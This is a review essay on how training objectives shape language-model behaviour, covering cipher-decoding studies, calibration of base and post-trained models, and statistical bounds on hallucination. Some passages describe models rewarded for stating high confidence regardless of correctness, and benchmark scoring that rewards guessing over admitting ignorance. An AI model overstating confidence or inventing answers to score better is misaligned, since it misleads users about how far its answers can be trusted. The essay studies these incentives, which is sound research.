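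This is stronger evidence for the output effect than overall accuracy is, because GPT-4 only had to copy the correct answer already in the text. Memorization probably also helped at a shift of 13, where GPT-4 may have recognized some encoded words directly. It repaired 55 faulty chains for probable words at that shift, compared with 34 at a shift of 4.

GPT-4's accuracy depended on writing out the letters. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell back to about the level without step-by-step reasoning. Many of its answers were then common words related to the topic, such as "encryption".

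### Changing the training objective

McCoy and colleagues tested a preview version of o1 on many of their original tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on shift ciphers rose from 47% when the answer was improbable to 92% when it was probable. It also did better on probable answers when translating Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists.

o1 was usually more accurate than the earlier models, but on ciphers the effect of probability had not faded. The gap of 45 points is no smaller than the 38 points between GPT-4's scores of 51% and 13%. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4's lower score was near zero and had little room to fall further.

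Task frequency seemed to have almost no effect on o1. Unlike the older models, it scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks tested. On acronyms, it got 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

### Ceiling effects and token counts

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on counting letters, first with reasoning turned off and then with it set high. Their combined accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%. Two Claude models scored 100% both times, so the test was too easy to show whether reasoning helped them (a ceiling effect).

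McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of o1's tasks harder. The original sorting task was easy because the first letter usually determined the order, so they used lists in which every word began with "i". o1 then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They also compared the rot-13 cipher with the much rarer rot-12 on messages of different probability. o1 did about equally well on both ciphers when the message was probable, but better on rot-13 when it was less probable.

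They also counted the tokens in o1's chain of thought, since OpenAI hid the text of these chains but reported their length. A model may solve a difficult problem by working longer, in which case the difficulty affects the token count but not the score. o1 used far more tokens on the rare acronym task than on the common one, despite nearly identical accuracy, and the same was true of ciphers. Token use hardly differed between the common and rare versions of the other three tasks. Improbable answers took more tokens than probable ones on all four tasks used to test output probability.

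Some independent evidence supports using token counts in this way. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared two of OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models with people solving the same problems. The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the model, task and effort setting. *GIM* (2026) reports that token use rose steadily with question difficulty across many models.

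The relationship can break down on very hard problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that three reasoning models used more tokens as puzzles became more complex, then fewer as they began to fail. This matters little for the acronym result, since o1 succeeded almost every time.

A longer chain also doesn't necessarily mean that a problem requires more computation. Palod (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained small models to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm. On unfamiliar mazes, the length of their output only loosely matched the number of steps the algorithm needed. The few cases where the two matched were closer to the training data, and Palod concludes that familiarity affects length more than complexity does. This is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' claim, since they predict that models will find rare tasks hard because those tasks are unfamiliar.

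Extra tokens on improbable answers may have a simpler cause. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested ciphers on two reasoning models with readable chains of thought, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. When the decoded text was nonsense, both models often wrote that their answers might be wrong because the words were not English. QwQ-32B frequently ran out of tokens before settling on an answer. If o1 did the same, it used some of its extra tokens to question an answer it had already found. This would still be an effect of output probability, but a reasonable one, since most messages people encode make sense.

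### Later models and models that run code

There appears to be no published replication of the full o1 study on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest tests each lack something.

*Strategy-Induct* reused Prabhakar and colleagues' cipher words. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 93.6% and 98.4% across the 25 shifts, depending on its effort setting, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 80%. But the test used only the most probable of the five word groups, so it can't show whether accuracy falls on improbable words.

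*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nine ciphers, giving them three examples from which to infer each rule. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable messages, o1-mini's accuracy fell from 24.25% to 5.83%, and that of Claude 3.5, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 59.17% to 25.08%. Models also often replaced words with synonyms, as expected if they were guessing part of the message from its meaning. These results fit the output effect, although adding noise changes more about a message than its probability.

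One result from the same benchmark fits the task effect less well. o1 scored 79% on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, and 60% on rot-13. o1-mini also did better on Atbash. Li and colleagues did not measure how common the two ciphers are, but rot-13 is the usual example of a cipher that models learn from the Internet.

*MemoReason* (2026) tested nine models on questions about factual documents and about versions of those documents with fictitious names and details. All nine reasoned significantly worse about the fictitious versions when the replacement changed the correct answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. A preference for probable answers would produce this pattern, but the models may also have remembered some of the real answers instead of working them out.

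Models that can run code can avoid the problem, because a program that shifts letters works equally well on any text. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a decoding or encoding function and also state the answer. The stated answers were often wrong, more often for nonsense than for English words. When the researchers ran the functions, all of them gave the correct result for every shift and both kinds of text. McCoy and colleagues had suggested adding components like these, which make no probabilistic judgments.

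A code tool helps only if the model uses it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that six open-weight models called tools by default, even on tasks they could have solved directly. That suggests a model with a code tool would usually run a program to decode a cipher. It would still have to copy the coded message into the program and the result into its answer, and at either step it could mistakenly replace an unlikely word with a likelier one. None of these studies tested whether that happens, so it is unknown whether output probability still affects the leading models of late 2026, with or without code.

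### Whether the explanation could fit any result

McCoy and colleagues conclude that fully explaining a system's behavior requires considering every kind of optimization applied to it. They argue that o1 did well on rule-based tasks because OpenAI trained it to reason, and that it remained sensitive to probability because its training probably also included a lot of next-word prediction.

This advice is sensible, but it makes a weak prediction because it does not specify how much each objective contributes. Training in reasoning could have explained the effects vanishing, and pretraining could have explained them staying as large as before. McCoy and colleagues mention both possibilities in their introduction and do not commit to either. It would have counted against their account if o1 had done better on improbable answers than on probable ones, but hardly anyone would have expected that.

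Training a model to reason does not always improve its performance on simple rules. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its chatbot V3. In Li and colleagues' tests, R1 outscored V3 on rot-13, 73% to 32%, but did worse on reversed text, 11% to 28%. Anyone who expected o1 to do well on rule-based tasks because of its training would have expected R1 to improve on both.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's sensitivity to probability could come from the way it generates text, as in earlier models, or from a preference for chains of thought that end in a plausible answer. Reinforcement learning could itself teach this preference, because correct answers to most training problems are plausible, so a model that avoids implausible answers will usually earn more reward. In that case the effect would not be only left over from training on next-word prediction, and more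 reinforcement learning of the same kind might not remove it.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of the same base model to decode ciphers, one on ordinary sentences and the other on random strings. If the effect is only left over from pretraining, it should shrink at a similar rate in both copies as they learn to decode. If the reward maintains the effect, it should last longer in the copy trained on ordinary sentences.

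## Calibrated confidence in base models

Training on log loss gives reason to expect base models to be calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. When a calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. A model that answers few questions correctly can still be calibrated, as long as its confidence is low.

### Why log loss rewards honest probabilities

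Suppose a model answers many similar questions with 70% confidence and gets 60% of them right. If q is the probability it gives to its answer and p is the share of answers that are right, its average log loss is:

−p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

When p is 0.6, the loss is 0.696 if q is 0.7 and 0.673 if q is 0.6. The model would therefore reduce its loss by about 0.023 nats per question if it lowered its confidence to match its accuracy (a nat is the unit of log loss when using natural logarithms). As in the earlier next-word example, the loss is lowest when q equals p.

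Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest probabilities get the best average score. One proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average Brier score is 0.25 at 70% confidence and 0.24 at 60%.

Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a model that is right 60% of the time would have an average penalty of 0.48 at 60% confidence, 0.46 at 70% and 0.40 at 100%. Under this rule, a model would minimize its penalty by reporting 100% confidence whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

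The reduction in log loss from correcting a model's confidence shrinks quickly as the error gets smaller. A model that is 61% confident and right 60% of the time could reduce its loss by only 0.0002 nats per question. Training on log loss therefore creates pressure to correct large errors in confidence but hardly any to correct small ones, so one should expect approximate rather than perfect calibration.

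### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

The prediction is easiest to test on multiple-choice questions, because the next token is the letter of the answer and its probability is the model's confidence. Researchers call calibration measured this way next-token calibration. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), an early study, reports that Google's T5 and similar early models were poorly calibrated on question answering, with confidence often close to 0 or 1.

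Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration generally improved with size. Question format mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the largest model chose that option too rarely, and accuracy and calibration fell.

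Kadavath and colleagues did not expect calibration when the prompt didn't list the answer options. The same answer can take many forms, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which split its probability.

They also found that preference training seemed to ruin calibration, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it on three sets of questions. Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities, so at 2.5 a split of 95% to 5% between two options becomes about 76% to 24%. Preference training had evidently exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it.

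OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the same contrast. The GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the post-trained model was significantly less calibrated.

### From tokens to meanings

Most questions people ask a chatbot are open-ended rather than multiple choice. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence on such questions by asking it the same question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go into one group.

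The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, its semantic confidence is 70%. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the reference answer. It is semantically calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is about 70%, and likewise at every other level.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue in three steps that a base model should have semantic calibration, even though pretraining scores tokens and never groups answers by meaning.

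The first step extends the example above to whole answers. Suppose a model's largest group is right 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 70%. The model could lower the probability of every wording in that group by a seventh and raise that of every other answer by a third. The group would then have 60% of the probability, and its wordings would keep their relative probabilities.

On the 60% of questions where the reference answer is in the largest group, the loss would rise by ln(7/6), or 0.154. On the other 40% it would fall by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average saving would again be 0.023 nats, although the loss now covers a whole answer scored token by token.

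Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated on the groups if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, where the adjustment may depend only on the model's confidence in its most probable group. This equivalence does not show that any real model meets either condition.

The second step is to assume that a pretrained model has already learned any easily learned adjustment that would lower its loss. This is a weaker assumption than that the model is the best possible predictor. It is still a conjecture, although a related theorem about neural networks of slightly different sizes gives it some support.

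The third step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris a less likely answer it has to change its probabilities from the first token onward. This requires estimating how likely it is to end up answering Paris, but not whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model that can make such estimates would need only a small extra calculation to make the adjustment, but they do not prove that training would find it.

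### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from this argument:

1. Base models that answer directly will be semantically calibrated.
2. Reinforcement learning and DPO can break this calibration, because they do not use log loss.
3. Chain of thought can break it, because a model often can't foresee its answer before working through the problem.

Only the first prediction rules out any result. The researchers say they have no reason to expect calibration in the other two cases, but their theory also allows it.

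A stronger version of the second prediction follows from the reward. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two answers, and these are their real chances of being correct. The model will be right 52% of the time if it samples answers at those rates (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but 60% of the time if it always gives the first answer. A reward for correctness therefore favors giving the same answer every time, which raises semantic confidence to 100% while accuracy is only 60%. Log loss would penalize this severely, because the model would assign zero probability to an answer that is correct 40% of the time.

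Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* and test it on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Training the model with a reward for correctness alone raised its average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence grew even though it became more accurate.

### The test on open-ended questions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets:

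- GSM8K, grade-school math problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level math problems
- TriviaQA, trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions chosen because GPT models found them hard

Each prompt included five example answers in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for math problems) a chain of thought. For the sentence answers, another language model extracted the short answer from each response, and for the factual questions it also judged which answers meant the same thing.

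Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and calibration error did not depend on a model's accuracy.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The most useful comparison was between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with DPO after that. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated. This fits the theory well, because the change of objective mattered rather than post-training itself.

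Base models that used chain of thought on math problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples. If 30 chains of thought reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers, the semantic confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer is correct. The theory predicted that calibration might fail here, but it did not predict the direction of the error.

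The researchers also tested the condition about foresight more directly. They gave Qwen2.5 base models a small adapter, a set of extra parameters trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. They trained the adapter to read a GSM8K question and immediately produce the distribution of final answers that the base model would eventually give, including the wrong ones.

The experiment covered five model sizes and three answer styles, for a total of 15 cases. The base model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter could predict the answers closely. Prediction errors were large and calibration was poor only in the chain-of-thought cases and the case where the smallest model answered in sentences.

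This is the most distinctive part of the evidence because it predicts which models will be calibrated without using any correct answers. But it covers only one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern comes from the difference between chain of thought and direct answers. The smallest model is more informative because its calibration was poor in one direct style, as expected from its adapter's errors.

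### Earlier findings and other explanations

The prediction only partly preceded the results. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that versions of all three predictions already existed, with varying amounts of evidence. Anyone who had read the GPT-4 report would have expected base models to be better calibrated than post-trained ones. The newer contributions are the explanation, the extension to open-ended answers, and the adapter test. The theory and the results appeared together, as in the first cipher paper.

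The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining data, so it may not apply to questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues give TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, as a case where miscalibration would be consistent with their theory. Kadavath and colleagues had found that large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when given the answer options. If both results are consistent with the theory, TruthfulQA can't test it.

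Calibration improves with size in the multiple-choice tests, which fits the rival explanation that calibration is part of being a capable model. But very small models are also well calibrated on open-ended questions, which does not fit. Image classifiers contradict a second explanation, that log loss always produces calibration, since many are trained with log loss and some of those are severely overconfident.

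Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on text outside the training set and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care more about the number of errors and often continue past that point. This explanation is plausible, but it means that knowing which loss function was used is not enough to predict calibration.

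The equivalence between calibration and having no easy way to improve the loss also holds for other proper scoring rules, so a model trained on a different proper loss should show similar behavior. The results therefore support a claim about proper scoring in general rather than next-token prediction in particular.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that supervised fine-tuning significantly damaged calibration and that RLHF afterward did little further harm, which seems to contradict the Mistral comparison. The damage grew with longer fine-tuning and was worse with poorly distributed synthetic data. The distinction between training loss and loss on new text may explain this result, since a model trained repeatedly on a small set of examples can keep lowering its loss on them while its predictions about other text get worse.

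The conversational format may also cause some of the overconfidence that people attribute to the reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

### Rewards that favor confident answers

Users often judge a chatbot's confidence by what it writes, such as "90% sure". This stated confidence can differ from both the probability the model assigns to the next token and the agreement among its sampled answers. Log loss gives no direct reason to expect stated confidence to be calibrated, because a base model learns how likely people are to write "90%" after an answer, whether or not such answers are right 90% of the time.

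Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, investigated why preference training raises the confidence that models state. They took answers that people had preferred or rejected and had reward models compare two copies of each, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave more reward to the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer. A language model trained on such a reward can therefore earn more by stating high confidence, whether or not it is right.

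The researchers then trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. In their best-controlled comparison, they trained Llama 3 8B on the same prompts with either the original reward model or the corrected one. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the error was 0.22 with the original reward model and 0.12 with the corrected one, while accuracy was about 77% with both. Little else in the setup changed, so this is good evidence that the reward affected stated confidence.

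For Llama 3, however, the calibration error was lower after ordinary preference training than before it in nine of twelve comparisons. Some of this improvement came from better math, with little sign of better judgment about when to be confident. On GSM8K with chain of thought, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. At those accuracies, a model that always claimed complete certainty would have had nearly the same errors, 0.45 and 0.26.

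Other changes to the reward may have little effect on calibration. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that rewarding Qwen3-8B for sycophancy raised its calibration error by only 0.006 over the base model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The training was short, so this is weak evidence either way.

### Adding calibration to the reward

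If rewards can damage calibration because they ignore it, a reward that includes a proper scoring rule should repair it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this by having a model state a confidence q with each answer and giving it this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second term is the Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence, even though its confidence would then be perfectly accurate. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The reward is therefore highest for the answer most likely to be right.

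Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score. A model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right would receive an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0. Both rules are proper, but the log loss penalty for uncertainty can outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

The researchers trained copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure.

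| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The base model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, which shows that semantic calibration guarantees little about the confidence numbers a model writes. The model rewarded only for correctness was apparently almost always certain. If it were always certain, getting 63% of its answers right would give an error of exactly 0.37, and the same calculation accounts for its error of 0.46 on the other datasets.

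The calibrated model also had instructions to reason about its uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Damani and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Adding the instructions to the model rewarded for correctness lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing them from the calibrated model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

This is the clearest case so far of a behavior changing as predicted when the objective changes. The prediction was easier than the one about base models, because the reward scored the same behavior that the researchers measured. The improvement on the six other datasets is more impressive, although an error of 0.21 is still large.

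*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a calibration reward that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. It rewards the model for answering correctly and for having its sampled answers agree more when they are correct. This agreement is closer than stated confidence to what Nakkiran and colleagues measured.

Ma and colleagues later reported that adding the Brier score to the reward lowered accuracy on competition mathematics. They prove that, under certain conditions, a training step that improves an overconfident model's accuracy tends to worsen its calibration, and vice versa. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which describes the best possible outcome rather than the steps training takes to reach it. When Ma and colleagues rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, Qwen3-8B's average calibration error fell from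 0.435 to 0.128, and its accuracy matched that of a model trained on correctness alone.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that training can also stop well short of the best outcome. In the three models they tested, fewer than 5% of answers came with a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model produces. They prove that how often a model states a confidence value limits how strongly training can push it toward or away from that value, so a model that nearly always says "95%" gets very little training in saying "30%".

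Training Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues reduced its calibration error but made its confidence no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model could have no calibration error by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, but that confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

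Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence before starting reinforcement learning. With the rewards unchanged, this improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers across five training methods. The difference came from the model's starting point, so a forecast based only on the reward would have missed it.

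## Invented facts and guessing

A model whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty about facts it has not learned will sometimes state falsehoods. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

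The training objective leads to two independent predictions about hallucination. The first is that a base model that fits its pretraining data well will invent arbitrary facts at a rate at least about equal to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in that data. The second is that a model graded only on its number of right answers will score higher by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know.

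### Facts that appear only once

An arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, is one that nobody could work out from other facts. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a 200 in 1,000, or 20%, chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about somebody whose birthday is not in the text.

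This works because each of the 1,001 statements, the original 1,000 plus the next one, is equally likely to have come last. The last statement is about somebody new exactly when that person appears only once among the 1,001. The chance of a new person is therefore the expected share of the 1,001 statements that are about people who appear only once, which is almost the same as the expected share for 1,000 statements.

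*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies this estimate to language models. If 20% of real birthday statements are about people missing from the training text, a model that matches the real statistics must give about 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in that text. Nothing in the text indicates which of those statements are true, so only about one in 365 will be. Nearly 20% of the birthday statements the model generates will therefore be false, even if every statement in its training text is true.

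A model could avoid these errors by repeating only what it had read, but it would give zero probability to every new statement, so its log loss on new text would be infinite. It would also be miscalibrated, because it would give all its probability to statements that make up only 80% of the real ones.

Kalai and Vempala's bound, in its simplest form, holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

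Here n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration is the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, after grouping statements to which the model assigns about the same probability.

The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples, contain no errors and state at most one fact each. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the rest. Kalai and Vempala's main example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. The third term is negligible for such sentences because each has an enormous number of false variants. If half of these facts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it states. Birthdays have only 364 false dates for each true one, which makes the third term 300/364, or 0.82, so the 2024 bound gives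 no guarantee in the 20% example.

### Producing statements is harder than judging them

Kalai and colleagues repaired this in 2025 with a more general argument, which compares writing valid statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are false ones picked at random. To use a language model as the judge, count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. The share of statements that this judge gets wrong is the misclassification rate, and it limits how well the model can write:

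error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 arises because each half of the test has half the weight. There are two ways for the judge to be wrong:

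- It accepts a false statement. The model then generates that statement with a probability above 1/E, but the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
- It rejects a valid statement. Suppose such statements make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model gives about 20% of its own probability to statements below the threshold. Valid ones can account for at most V/E of that, since there are few of them and each has a probability of 1/E or less. Almost all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

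A version of the theorem with prompts covers questions such as "When was this person born?" This question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the dates, each date gets 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. If 20% of the questions are about such people, the misclassification rate is 10%, and the error rate is at least 20% minus 0.5 percentage points (2/364) minus δ.

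Estimating the 20% from the share of facts seen once adds another correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The correction is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate no higher than the once-seen share plus 13/√N, so arbitrary facts alone don't force a calibrated model to make many more errors than that.

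A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem accounts for this through δ. If the training data answers 90% of the questions, "I don't know" should get 10% of the probability. This model gives it 100%, so δ is 0.9, which is enough to cancel the bound. Its log loss would again be infinite, so pretraining strongly discourages this behavior, but post-training can encourage it. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions.

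The bound thus applies to well-calibrated base models and does not set a minimum for chatbots, which are often less calibrated. It also assumes that people ask about each subject as often as the training data mentions it. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more invented facts than the share of facts seen only once in training suggests.

### Testing which facts models invent

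Hallucination was well known in the field before the theory existed. In 2023, lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited cases a chatbot had made up. The theory should therefore be judged on how well it predicts which facts models invent, not on predicting that they hallucinate at all.

The broad pattern of errors fits the theorem. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data, while the birthdays of obscure people often appear only once, in an obituary. GPT-4 also did far better on often-mentioned people in McCoy and colleagues' birthday test. But we could predict the same pattern without the theorem, just by assuming that models do better on more familiar facts.

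Kalai and Vempala's theory fits invented references less well. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as the author's website, other papers and library indexes, so few should be once-seen facts. The theory therefore gives no statistical reason for a base model to invent references, yet invented ones are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. This is reasonable and doesn't contradict their theorem, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate. But it means that the share of once-seen facts can badly underestimate how often a model will be wrong.

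Arithmetic and letter counting also fall outside the bound, because they follow rules. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model, which receives tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells out the word and reliably finds the single D. Kalai and colleagues also list other causes of hallucination, including unusual questions and errors in the training text, such as popular misconceptions. Because these causes could explain any amount of hallucination, only a well-calibrated model that invented fewer facts than the bound requires could refute the theory.

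Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each fact was a list from a movie database giving an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model trained on 10,000 of these lists and generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

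The direction is as predicted, but the slope is only half what the simple rule suggests. By that rule, a model whose facts all appear once should invent nearly everything it states. The full bound allows for the difference because it subtracts miscalibration, which also increased with the share of facts seen once. Miao and Kearns found that the size of each effect varied a great deal between models and datasets, so they use the theorem to predict the direction of an effect but not its size. If a model saw 20% of its facts once, it is therefore unreliable to conclude that it invents at least 20% of what it states unless its calibration is known.

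They then fine-tuned small Transformer models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. They kept the amount of training the same and varied the share of facts that appeared only once from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models hallucinated consistently less when this share was lower.

In their most distinctive test, the researchers made models overconfident, which might reduce hallucination if calibration forces a model to invent facts. They did this by repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, with a once-seen share of 28%, the hallucination rate fell by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without knowing the theory, few people would have expected worse calibration to help.

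A simpler explanation is that a model that has read some biographies ten extra times may write those biographies more often, a side effect Miao and Kearns warn about. The result also depended on the type of model. In both GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Most current chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of model they use. Neither this study nor the papers by Kalai and colleagues measured what share of facts appeared only once in the training data of a large commercial model.

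### Why accuracy scores favor guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a date. The second prediction is that developers will have little reason to teach this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know."

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. If a wrong answer costs nothing, answering earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer costs three points, answering earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of L points, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds L/(1 + L):

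| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Above 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | Above 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | Above 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | Above 90% |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. For this reason, some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers.

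Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential AI benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply should get 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors should get 5 or 6, so WildBench may also favor guessing.

Benchmark scores usually influence a model indirectly, when developers use them to choose between datasets, training methods and versions of the model, rather than as a training objective. The prediction therefore assumes that developers care more about accuracy than about the number of errors. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers encourages guessing directly, because it never rewards abstaining.

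Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, show how accuracy can favor the less reliable model. They gave two small OpenAI models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with instructions to make a best guess:

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
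|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
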